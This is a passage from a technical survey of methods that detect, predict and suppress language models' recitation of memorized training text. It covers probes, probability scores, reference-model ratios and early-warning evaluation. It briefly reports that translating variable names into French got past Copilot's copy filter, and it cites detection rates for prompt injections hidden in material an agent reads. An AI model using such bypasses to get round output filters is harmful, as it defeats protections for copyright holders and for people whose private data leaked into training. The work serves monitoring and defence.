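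A full paraphrase is further from verbatim copying and closer to what *FictionalQA* calls factual memorization. Some models seem to paraphrase text that others copy. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and asked them to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of the riddles nearly verbatim. Qwen3.5 397B did so for only 3% but closely paraphrased many others, so a detector of exact copies might find almost nothing in its output.

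There seems to be no published test of whether a detector trained on exact copies transfers to paraphrases that a model generates from memory. Several results come close:

- Rupa and Andy used paraphrases as their *negative* examples. Their altered MIT licence begins "Permission is explicitly denied", and the probe learns to classify it as novel. Such a probe might well ignore a close paraphrase that the model had drawn from memory.
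- He and colleagues' detector often recognised reworded mathematics problems, but the rewording was in the question, not in text that the model generated.
- *ISACL* (2025) reports lower accuracy on non-literal than on literal copying, but its detector for non-literal copying was trained on non-literal examples.

The methods for suppressing recitation have a similar limit, since Zhang, Shang and Li state that theirs mainly targets word-for-word reproduction.

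The Hubble models, which were trained on planted book passages, would allow a direct test. Wei and colleagues scored the models' continuations of these passages with both exact match and ROUGE-L. A researcher could train a probe only on the exact continuations and then apply it to those with ROUGE-L scores between, say, 0.5 and 0.9. Comparing the results with the partner model's would show how much of that overlap comes from ordinary prediction.

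## Internal signals compared with output probabilities

An internal detector is worth the extra work only if it catches recitations that simpler methods miss. Those methods use the model's token probabilities, the words of the text, or a search of the training data. Comparisons so far have had mixed results. On memorized idioms, using the probabilities at every layer was only slightly more accurate than using the last layer's alone, but memTrace far outperformed perplexity on several sets of texts.

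### Scores from token probabilities

Let p_t(v) be the probability the model gives to token v at position t, and x_t the token that appears there. The average loss over a window of w tokens is

loss = −(1/w) Σ log p_t(x_t)

and the average output entropy over the same window is

H = −(1/w) Σ Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Recitation should lower both. A monitor can compute the entropy before the model has picked the next token, whereas the loss depends on which token it picks.

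Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data that models memorize, gives the formula as

MinK = (1/k) Σ log p_t(x_t), summed over the k least likely tokens

where k is K% of the tokens in the text. The idea is that a text the model has not seen will usually contain a few very unlikely words, even if the rest is easy to predict. Suppose a model reads a ten-token web template and gives nine tokens a probability of 0.99 and a new name a probability of 0.01. The average log-probability is −0.47, but Min-20%, which averages only the two lowest values, is −2.31. Min-K% would therefore do badly on the memorized templates with new names that Slonski's probe recognised. It also loses much of its signal when the model is writing, because greedy decoding rarely picks a very unlikely token, whether or not the text is memorized.

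A normalised version of the score compares the log-probability of each token with what the model expects at that position:

z_t = (log p_t(x_t) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution, and σ_t is its standard deviation. Including them adjusts the score for positions where many words are possible. But if only two tokens are possible and the observed one has probability q, the formula reduces to √((1 − q)/q), which is 0.33 for q = 0.9 and 0.10 for q = 0.99. The score falls as the model becomes more certain, so a perfectly recited passage can score lower than one the model half remembers. *TRAP* reports the score for comparison with earlier work but warns against relying on it when the model is nearly certain.

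All of these scores measure confidence, and confidence has more than one cause. Consider two sentences:

- "At the end of the day, actions speak louder than words."
- "Alice's phone number is 555-0142."

Suppose a model has memorized the phone number and gives a probability of 0.98 to each of the last seven tokens in both sentences. The average loss is then 0.02 for both, and their Min-K% scores are also equal. If the remaining probability always falls on a single other token, both have an entropy of 0.14 bits. No threshold on these scores would flag the phone number without also flagging the cliché.

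One common correction, which Yu and colleagues include among their baselines, divides perplexity by a measure of how well a standard compression program shrinks the text. This helps with text that repeats itself, such as a list, but does little for a cliché that occurs once, because the program has no information about how common the phrase is elsewhere.

### Output entropy where the continuation begins

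*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* measured output entropy over 10,000 sentences in Pythia models of several sizes. Each model read 32 tokens of training text and then continued it by greedy decoding. The study grouped the sentences by whether the model reproduced all, half or none of the true continuation.

Entropy was lower for memorized sentences. Around token 32, where the continuation begins, it dropped for fully memorized and half-memorized sentences and rose sharply for unmemorized ones. The drop was smaller for fully memorized sentences than for half-memorized ones. The drop was also smaller in larger models, while the rise for unmemorized sentences stayed about the same. These results are averages over many sentences, so they don't show how reliably entropy would classify a single sentence.

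The sudden change at token 32 is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose that position, and nothing in the text changes there, because the prompt and the continuation come from the same memorized passage. But a sentence counts as memorized only if the model's first prediction after the cut is right, and as unmemorized only if that prediction is wrong. Models are usually more certain when they are right, so this rule alone would separate the two entropy curves at the cut. The experiment also contains no transition from novel text to a recited passage, which a monitor would have to detect.

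Entropy was also lower in the prompts of memorized sentences, where the grouping rule has no direct effect. This is better evidence that a model is more certain throughout a memorized passage, although the memorized passages may also have been easier to predict.

The same study trained a small transformer to label each generated token as memorized or not, using the last layer's hidden states and statistics such as entropy. For Pythia-12B, it labelled 80.3% of tokens correctly in 16-token continuations and 82.1% in 64-token ones. It labelled every token correctly in only 10.9% of the 16-token continuations and 6.0% of the 64-token ones, and most of these were sentences that Pythia had memorized little of. The study gives no score for using entropy alone or for always guessing the more common label, so the results don't show what the hidden states added.

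### A second model as a reference

A second model can help distinguish memorized text from common phrases. If it also predicts a phrase confidently, the phrase is probably common. Researchers used this idea early on to find memorized text in GPT-2. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number* (2021) reports that they generated 600,000 samples and selected 1,800 with abnormally high likelihood, for instance compared with the likelihood under a smaller version of GPT-2. Of these, 604 contained text copied from the training set. The best versions of the method were right about 70% of the time, but nobody knows how many of the unselected samples also contained copied text.

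Zhang, Shang and Li make this comparison for each token with their score ω(t), the target model's log-probability minus the reference model's. Suppose the reference knows the cliché but has never seen Alice's number, so it can only guess each digit:

| | Cliché | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token, target model | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of each token, reference model | 0.97 | 0.10 |
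| ω for each token | 0.01 | 2.28 |
| Sum over seven tokens | 0.07 | 15.98 |

The target model is only 1.07 times as likely as the reference to produce the end of the cliché, but 8.7 million times as likely to produce the phone number.

To test ω, Zhang, Shang and Li included sequences in the training data of some models and left them out for others, then measured how much inclusion improved the model's predictions at each position. In models trained under the same setup, ω identified the 10% of positions with the largest gains with an AUROC of 0.99. Their AUROC of 0.95, against 0.48 for the target model's confidence, comes from a harder test that used scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models to predict the gains measured in Pythia-6.9B.

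With an AUROC of 0.48, confidence was no better than chance at finding the tokens whose prediction depended most on training on the sequence. This result doesn't show whether confidence can distinguish a recited passage from a novel one, which is a different task. The test also favours ω, because the labels are differences between a model trained on the sequence and one that wasn't. When the label was instead whether including the sequence in training changed the model's top prediction, the AUROC of ω fell to 0.83 within the same setup and 0.81 across models. That label is closer to recitation, since greedy decoding reproduces a passage only if each correct token is the top prediction.

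Zhang, Shang and Li tested the cliché problem more directly by comparing text from the training data with predictable text the model had not seen. At thresholds that caught 90% of the training text, confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of the predictable text and ω flagged none. The researchers call this control exploratory, but it is one of the few direct measurements of how often predictable text causes false positives in a confidence-based detector.

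On ordinary text from the Pile, positions with a positive ω were 7.7 times as likely as other positions to begin a 20-token copy. But across twelve combinations of model and dataset, between 47% and 94% of positions had a positive ω, and the top tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total. A monitor would do better to add up ω over a stretch of text than to use its sign at a single token.

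The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Zhang, Shang and Li tried three references that had not seen the test sequences, including one trained on entirely different data, and all three separated exposed from unexposed sequences with an AUROC of 1.00. Using a copy of the target model with random noise added as the reference gave an AUROC of only 0.58. In another test, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.49 as they increased the reference's exposure to the sequences.

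This is a serious limitation for famous texts. Any competent reference model has probably also memorized the Gettysburg Address and common software licences, so the ratio would be near zero while the target recites them. An early checkpoint of the target has seen less training data, but it is also worse at language, so ω will be positive at many tokens that the target learned to predict without memorizing. The method should work best for rare passages, where there is also the least evidence for internal detectors.

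The ratio uses only output probabilities, so its success suggests that detection doesn't require access to a model's internal states. It does require a second model that runs alongside the first and divides text into the same tokens. Zhang, Shang and Li's steering method uses the ratio only to build a probe on the target's hidden states, so it doesn't need the second model once the probe is built. Their probes separated memorized from other sequences with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 to 0.93 in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are lower than the ratio's, but the ratio was tested on different models and texts, so the difference doesn't measure how much worse the probe performs.

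### Text classifiers and exact matching

A text classifier ignores the model altogether. A simple one turns a passage into a list of word scores f_w, which are high for words that are frequent in the passage but rare elsewhere, and computes

p = σ(Σ β_w f_w + b)

with one learned weight β_w per word. Such a classifier can learn that "hereby" and "warranty" often occur in recited licences. It can't learn whether a particular model has memorized a particular licence. If one model has trained on a poem and another hasn't, the classifier gives the poem the same score for both.

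Patel and Wang compared text classifiers with probes trained to detect regurgitated training data. The probes did better in a wide range of tests on new kinds of data, needed fewer training examples and had fewer parameters. The abstract gives no figures and mentions no comparison with methods based on the model's output probabilities. One would expect any method with information about the model, including token loss, to do better than text classifiers, so the result supports using signals from the model but doesn't show that they have to come from the hidden states.

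Exact matching, by contrast, needs no training. If D_n is the set of all n-token sequences in a reference corpus, the detector fires when

(x_{t−n+1}, …, x_t) is in D_n

A compact data structure called a Bloom filter can do this check quickly, but it occasionally produces false matches. According to *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar check, an optional filter that withheld suggestions if about 150 characters of code, not counting spaces and line breaks, matched public code on GitHub.

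Small changes defeat the method. The same paper reports that translating the variable names in a prompt from English to French got around Copilot's filter, and the model then produced memorized code with French names. An internal detector may have an advantage here because probes tolerate a few changed words, although they also fail on heavier rewording.

Exact matching can also flag text that the model did not need to memorize. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives an example from Pythia-6.9B. Given a list of medical abbreviations that breaks off after "SGOT:", the model writes the full name, "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", and goes on to the next abbreviation. The output matches the training data word for word, but a model that knows what the abbreviations stand for could produce it without having memorized the passage, though this may not matter for a copyright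 filter.

### Detectors that read the whole output distribution

Loss uses only the probability of each actual token and ignores the rest of the distribution. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.5, which may have one equally likely competitor or fifty competitors with a probability of 0.01 each. The loss is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first and 3.8 bits in the second. Similarly, a token with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's first choice among many options or a poor alternative to an obvious word.

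The detector LOS-Net learns directly from the model's output distributions. For each position, it takes the 1,000 highest probabilities in order, the probability of the token that actually appeared, and that token's rank. A small transformer with about a million parameters processes this sequence and produces one score for the text. Sorting the probabilities removes the information about which token each one belongs to, so the same detector can run on models with different vocabularies. The detector takes about 10 microseconds per text.

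Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net can approximate loss, Min-K% and its normalised version as closely as desired, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the necessary settings. In their experiments, LOS-Net outperformed every baseline they tested, both at detecting false answers and at detecting texts from the training data. They also trained versions that received only the actual tokens' probabilities and ranks, and these did substantially worse. Because these versions learned from the same labels as LOS-Net, comparing them with it isolates the value of the wider distribution better than comparing plain loss with it would.

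Neither task is recitation, and LOS-Net, like memTrace, can exploit incidental differences between the two sets of labelled texts. It is still a stronger baseline for internal detectors than average loss. A probe may beat average loss because it learned from labels, and a detector trained on the output distribution also learns from labels.

### How much of the hidden state survives in the output

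For the last layer, simple algebra gives most of the answer. The scores that enter the softmax are the model's *logits*:

logits = W · norm(h(L))

In Llama-3-8B, the final hidden state h(L) has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The complete logits therefore give far more equations than unknowns, and with the output matrix W, one can normally solve them for norm(h(L)). This means a probe on the last layer has access to almost no information that the complete logits lack. It can still outperform the loss, because the loss uses only a very small part of the output. Only earlier layers can hold information that is missing from the final layer.

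However, few people have the complete logits, and a detector would have to learn which of them matter. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a limited number of logits reveals in three models that handle images and text. They gave each model a picture of several objects and a question to answer in one word, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then used linear probes to try to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states, tuned-lens trajectories, or highest final logits.

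The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns show accuracy for the colour and size of the object in the question. The third shows the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 final logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Trajectories of 2 tokens through all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
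| Final logits, 2 per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Final logits, 15 per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The two most important logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", reveal little about the picture. With 2 logits per layer (66 to 82 in total in these models), a probe recovers the colour as well as it does from the best hidden state. The trajectories, which contain the same number of values, are no better for the object in the question but slightly better for counting the other objects. With several hundred logits, the hidden state's advantage is small for the object in the question but still clear for the rest of the scene.

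If recitation is like the colour of the sphere, a good detector could find it in the output distribution without reading any hidden states. This seems plausible because recalling a passage changes which words are likely next. If recitation is more like the background objects, reading the hidden states would still give a detector an advantage. For example, they might contain a trace of where a word came from that has no effect on the probabilities, if the model would have predicted the word anyway. Nobody has run this experiment on memorized text, and reciting a page is very different from giving a one-word answer about a picture.

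The result also depends on how many logits the user can see. Many companies show outside users at most the top 20. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this limit, the best accuracy for colour in the same model fell from 0.85 to 0.48. Some services show none, which is why *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a study of models as text annotators, could not compute Min-K% for most of the frontier models it tested. These limits affect outside auditors, but not a developer who can read the hidden states, since that developer can also read every logit.

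### What a fair comparison requires

A probe and an output-probability baseline should be compared on the same labels, and those labels must not favour either method. Slonski's neuron-based labels favour a probe on the same model, while labels based on loss or probability, such as Rupa and Andy's, favour the baseline. Labels from planted passages or a search of the training data avoid this problem.

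The negative examples should include predictable text that the model has not memorized. A stricter design would match every memorized passage with a novel one of equal loss and entropy, so that neither measure could distinguish the two groups better than chance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced their groups in a similar way, though not to study recitation.

The baseline should be the best one available to someone with the same access to the model. For a developer, that means a classifier trained on the output distribution, and probably a reference model as well. Yu and colleagues take a similar approach, with one group of baselines that uses only likelihoods, a second that receives the same inputs as their own method, and a third that reads raw hidden states. One can also train one classifier on the output distribution and another on the output distribution plus hidden states. The difference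 between their scores directly estimates how much the hidden states add.

The last requirement is a fixed false-alarm rate, with the threshold set before the test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows that the data used to set the threshold can change which detector performs better. It compares a probe with a text classifier at detecting malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. When the researchers set the thresholds on traffic from the new application under test, the text classifier stopped 87% of successful attacks and the probe 74%. When they used the same detectors with thresholds kept from the training applications, the text classifier stopped 38% and the probe 82%.

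A recitation probe with a fixed threshold can likewise fire at different rates on different kinds of text. Zhang, Shang and Li set their threshold so that the probe would fire at 10% of positions in text from the Pile. It fired at 10.1% of positions in other text from the Pile, but at 12.7% in chat instructions and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. A monitor with that threshold would interrupt chat instructions more than three times as often as answers full of numbers.

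Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many examples. If a detector raises no false alarms on N independent texts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/N)

which is 3.6% for 100 texts and 0.37% for 998. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,700 texts without a single false alarm. Several of the probe experiments used fewer than 50 novel texts.

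The studies that come closest to a fair comparison used the same labels for both sides but differ on the other points:

| Detector | Negative examples | Compared with | Result given as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at all layers, on idioms | idioms the model got wrong | last layer's probability | accuracy |
| LogitTrace | problems from other benchmarks | perplexity | catch rates at unequal false-alarm rates |
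| memTrace | unseen texts from the same sources | perplexity and other methods | AUROC |
| AttenMIA, on generated text | continuations least like the original | best score from output probabilities | correlation with overlap |
| Target-reference ratio | predictable text the model had not seen | target model's confidence | false alarms at a 90% catch rate |

No published study appears to meet all four requirements for an internal detector of recitation, so the large advantages some internal detectors have shown over perplexity may shrink against a stronger baseline. The test of the target-reference ratio was the only one that both used predictable text as negative examples and held one of the error rates fixed, but it compared two scores that come from output probabilities. Fedzechkina and colleagues gave every representation the same labels and the same kind of probe, but tested facts about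 pictures.

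## Warning before memorized text is produced

A recitation monitor can check a finished response, detect recitation in progress, or warn of recitation before it starts. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on finished text, but only an advance warning lets a developer prevent recitation rather than cut it short.

A detector can classify finished responses accurately but still flag recitation too late to prevent it. Suppose a model recites a song from token 201 to token 400 of its response. Detectors commonly score a whole response by taking the highest score of any token. The detector then gets the same credit whether that peak comes at token 190, when an alarm could still prevent the copy, or at token 390, when the user already has nearly the whole song.

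De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how large this gap can be for a different failure, in which a model falls into a repetition loop and never gets out. They changed the scores of three trained probes within each response but kept the highest score, so the AUROC stayed at 0.998 or above. When they shuffled the scores at random, the first alarm came before the loop in about 95% of the responses with an alarm. When they erased every score except the highest, this happened in only 1% to 2%. Neither version is a usable monitor, but both have the same AUROC as the original probes.

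De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital system for predicting sepsis that had the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had started ordering tests or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### Where recitations start

How early a warning must come depends on where the recitation starts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing copyright risk, used 180 excerpts from copyrighted books as prompts and recorded where each continuation first overlapped with the book. These first overlaps clustered at the very start of the continuation and quickly became rarer after that, as expected when the prompt already places the model inside the passage. When recitation starts this early, the model has generated little or no text beforehand, so a warning has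 to come from the prompt.

Other recitations can begin later. When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with new sentences that resembled the training data, the output often led into standard text of the same genre, such as an open-access licence notice after an academic sentence. In these cases a monitor may have some generated text to analyze before the copying begins.

### ISACL

*ISACL* tests whether a model's hidden states on the prompt can predict copying. A model processes the whole prompt before it generates its first token. ISACL takes the last layer's hidden states at this point, averages them over all the prompt's tokens, and passes the average S to a small neural classifier:

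M(S) = down(up(S) × SiLU(gate(S)))

Here up, gate and down are learned linear maps, and SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) is a smooth function that lets the gate pass or suppress each entry. A sigmoid converts the result into a probability.

The training examples are excerpts from well-known novels, such as *Dune* and *The Hobbit*. The model continues each excerpt, and ISACL uses ROUGE-L to measure how much the continuation overlaps with the real one. ISACL labels the fraction p of texts with the highest overlap as "leakage", puts the fraction p with the lowest overlap in the other class, and discards the rest. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for three values of p.

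| Model | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% | p = 30%, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 91.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.8% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 94.5% |

The paper's headline range of 91.88% to 95.05% comes only from the 70-billion-parameter model, with p at 20% or 30%. The smaller models scored between 71% and 87% in the same settings. As a baseline, *ISACL* asked each language model whether its next sentence would copy a literary work, and the answers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. For the largest model, the classifier took 0.13 seconds, while generating a continuation and checking it took 1.68 seconds.

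The version of ISACL with retrieval searches a database for the text that follows the excerpt in the book, encodes that text with a separate language model, and gives the encoding to the classifier along with the hidden states. The database contains every excerpt in the experiment together with its true continuation, so the search never fails. A deployed system would often have no matching entry. If it had one, it could simply compare the output with the stored text during generation.

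Discarding the texts with middling overlap makes the task much easier than real use, where a monitor must also judge prompts whose overlap will turn out to be middling. Setting p to 10% excludes four-fifths of the texts. Accuracy falls in every model as more of them are included, and *ISACL* gives no result for the full set.

The labels are also relative to each model, so the top 30% of a small model's continuations might contain few real recitations, while the top 30% from a model that has memorized much of a book might be nearly complete copies. *ISACL* attributes larger models' better results to richer hidden states, but a wider gap between the two classes could produce the same trend.

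The classifier may partly recognise which book an excerpt comes from. *ISACL* splits the texts into training and test sets at random, so excerpts from one novel can appear in both, and a model may have memorized some novels far better than others. The list of books includes the first Harry Potter novel twice, under its British and American titles. For the largest model at p = 30%, averaging hidden states over the prompt gave 93% accuracy, while using only the last token's hidden state gave 63%. The model produces its first word from the last token's state, but the useful information seems to be spread across the excerpt, as it would be if the classifier were identifying the book.

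*ISACL* includes a test on books from 2025, which the largest model can't have seen in training. More than 90% of the continuations had a ROUGE-L below 0.15, and none was above 0.20. *ISACL* concludes that there were too few high-overlap texts to form two classes, and doesn't report what share of the excerpts the existing classifier flagged. That share could have given a false-alarm rate, because the excerpts are good examples of harmless prompts from novels.

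Accuracy was 47% to 63% on non-literal copying, where a model reuses a book's events or characters in a new story, even with the largest model and the middle discarded. The two classes should be about equal in size, so this is close to guessing.

*ISACL* does not compare its classifier with one based on token probabilities. A simple baseline would be the score that *Anchored Decoding* computes from the prompt. This score averages the target-reference ratio over the five prompt tokens where the ratio is largest, using a small model trained on openly licensed text as the reference. Excerpts from copyrighted books tended to score higher than prompts for new stories or biographies. *Anchored Decoding* doesn't report how often a threshold on this score would misclassify a prompt.

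### Predicting the topic instead of the copy

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar classifier as a working filter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on five old novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, until it had memorized them. They then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 20. The positive examples were excerpts from these novels and questions about their plots. The negative examples were excerpts from other books and short factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.936, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 87% of the positives and 11.3% of the negatives.

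Unlike ISACL's labels, these depend on the prompt's topic, not on what the model writes next. In the final test, the filter refused 84% of the plot questions and 16% of the factual questions it was supposed to allow. Alshehyari and colleagues describe this as "closer to broad topical blocking than to copyright-specific intervention".

Their results on book excerpts support that description. Without the filter, 45 of 200 excerpts led the model to copy more than half of the words that came next in the book. The filter let through 26 excerpts, including 5 of those 45. It therefore stopped 40 of the 45 (89%), but it also stopped 134 of the other 155 (86%). Some of those 155 would have led to shorter copies, but the filter still hardly distinguished the excerpts that caused extensive copying from the rest.

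Detectors that see only the prompt have another limit, which better labels would not remove. When a model samples its output, the same prompt can lead to a recitation on one attempt and not on the next. Barmina and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each prompt. With everyday sentences as prompts, between 3.3% and 7.2% of prompts led to a copy of at least 50 tokens in one or more of the ten outputs, but only 0.4% to 0.9% of all outputs contained such a copy. If the two lower percentages go together, and the two higher ones do too, prompts that led to any copying did so in only about one output in eight. A detector that flagged exactly these prompts would still give a false warning for most of their outputs.

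Copying is more predictable when the prompt comes from the opening of a training document. Between 21.1% and 35.9% of these prompts led to a copy at least once, and 9.0% to 13.6% of all outputs from them contained one. The prompts that ever led to a copy therefore did so in about four attempts out of ten. Prompt-based warnings should work best when a user pastes in part of a memorized text. For ordinary prompts, a monitor has to keep running while the model writes.

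### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol, PREWARN, for testing monitors of this kind. It applies to any failure that starts at an identifiable token. So far they have used it only on repetition loops, and apparently no one has published a test of it on recitation.

The first step is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate β and set the threshold on a separate validation set:

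τ = the lowest threshold at which at most a share β of harmless responses raise an alarm

The threshold then stays fixed while the monitor runs on the test responses. Finally, the tester compares the position of each alarm with the onset. *Warning coverage* is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset at which the score reaches the threshold. The *early-warning rate* is the share of failing responses with an alarm whose first alarm comes before the onset.

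A detector can get a high early-warning rate by luck if failures tend to start late, because it then has more chances to fire before they do. PREWARN therefore compares the detector with random alarms that flag each token with the same small probability and have the same false-alarm rate as the detector.

For the case study, De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every response in the test set that reached the length limit. Between 3% and 9% of the responses to the main test prompts ended in a loop. The researchers trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began, so that they would learn to recognise what comes before a loop as well as the loop itself. The table gives results at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

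| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Early-warning rate, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate, low output entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before the loop | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The probes warned before most loops in Apertus and Llama but not in Mistral, although their AUROC was nearly the same for all three models. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999, even though it can never warn before a loop starts.

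The choice of layer mattered much more for warning than for classification. In Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. The researchers also ranked 27 ways of training a probe by their warning coverage on test data. Ranking them by AUROC on validation data matched this order only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.33), while ranking them by warning coverage on validation data matched it closely (0.94). A developer who picks the layer of a recitation probe by its AUROC could easily end up with one that warns too late.

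Low output entropy warned of loops less often than random alarms did because it is a sign of a loop only once the text has started to repeat. Here the hidden states clearly contained information that this simple measure missed. But the entropy rule had no trained weights, and a classifier trained on the full output distribution might have warned earlier.

The probes may succeed partly by tracking response length. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a harmless response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a response was long. The probes also gave fewer early warnings on programming and medical questions, two kinds of prompts they had not trained on. The early-warning rate fell to 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral, though the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%.

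It is unclear how much of this applies to recitation. A loop may build up gradually as a response becomes more repetitive, but a single sampled word could lead a model into a memorized passage. In that case, there may be nothing to detect 100 tokens earlier.

The onset of a recitation is also harder to define. A search of the training data can find where an exact match begins, but the first few words may match by chance. Barmina and colleagues found that test sentences that did not appear in full in the training data still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. If the onset is marked several tokens too early, a timely alarm will look late. An error of that size matters little for a loop with a 256-token warning window, but it could determine the result if the useful warning is only five tokens long.

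### Output entropy before the onset

One study has measured what happens just before a recitation. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) examined outputs from runs meant to make models emit training data. They averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over the five tokens before each memorized passage, and compared this with the average over the first five generated tokens of runs that produced no memorized text.

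| | Before a memorized passage | Runs without memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| First setting | 6.64 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Second setting | 7.21 bits | 3.81 bits |

An entropy of 6.64 bits corresponds to about 100 equally likely next tokens, and 6.10 bits to about 69. The difference is much larger in the second setting, at 148 tokens against 14. The models were less certain than usual just before they began to recite. Entropy tends to be low once recitation is under way, so a monitor that checks only for low entropy would miss the high entropy that precedes it.

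The two groups of tokens come from different positions in the output, which weakens the comparison. A memorized passage can start anywhere, while the control tokens are always the first five, and entropy may change with position for reasons unrelated to memorization. It would be better to compare five tokens from the same position in both kinds of run. The study also reports only averages, so readers can't work out how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

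Ko and colleagues describe high entropy as a necessary precursor to recitation, though they do not claim it is sufficient. Two pairs of averages are too little evidence that it is necessary. The claim also seems unlikely to hold when the prompt is part of a memorized passage, since *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* found lower entropy in the prompts of memorized sentences. A rise in entropy may be typical only of recitations that begin after the model has been producing other text. Even in those cases, high entropy is also common in ordinary writing, where many next words are often possible, and memorized text rarely follows.

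### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a recitation, and a detector catches 95% of recitations but also flags 5% of the other responses. In 100,000 responses, it would raise 5,090 alarms, of which only 95, or about 2%, would be correct.

In general, if π is the share of responses that recite, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

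share of alarms that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The next table applies this formula to several rates of recitation, with r fixed at 95%. The 0.1% rate comes from the example, and the others are the highest that Barmina and colleagues measured for each kind of output.

| What counts as recitation | Rate | Correct alarms, f = 5% | Correct alarms, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole output is a copy of 50 tokens or more, ordinary sentences as prompts | 0.03% | 0.6% | 22% |
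| The example above | 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| The output contains such a copy, prompts similar to the training data | 2.8% | 35% | 96% |
| The output contains such a copy, openings of training documents as prompts | 13.6% | 75% | 99% |

About half of the examples in the experiments on prompts are positive, so the results don't show how often an alarm would be correct when recitation is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 led to a recitation, and Alshehyari and colleagues' classifier still caught 87% of those prompts and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the rest, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The real false-alarm rate could be much lower for users who never mention the five novels, or higher for users who often discuss them.

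Some correct alarms would also come too late to be warnings. If a third of the 95 correct alarms in the example came after the onset, as happened with loops in Apertus, only about 63 of the 5,090 alarms would be both correct and early.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays or removes some warnings. In Apertus, De Negri and colleagues also trained a version of the probe that adjusts the layers below it and needs a second pass through them. Its first alarm came before the loop in 70% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but in only 43% at a rate of 1%. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

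## Stopping or steering a recitation in progress

A system that detects a recitation can stop the response, discard the text and sample again, or change the model's activations to steer the output away from the memorized passage. According to *Obliviate* (2025), a paper on removing memorized text from a trained model, companies mainly use filters that block copyrighted output, together with training that teaches models not to produce it.

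Stopping a response takes no extra computation, but every false alarm leaves a user without an answer. In the last section's example, where one response in 1,000 contained a recitation, the detector would block 95 recitations and 4,995 harmless responses. The system must also delay its output to keep the start of the passage from the user. If alarms come up to 20 tokens after the recitation begins, the delay must be 20 tokens, or 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

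### Discarding the text and trying again

Rejection sampling keeps drawing responses until one passes the detector:

1. The model samples a complete draft.
2. The detector scores the draft.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the system releases the draft.
4. Otherwise the system discards the draft, and the model samples a new one from the same prompt. After a fixed number of failures, the system gives up and refuses.

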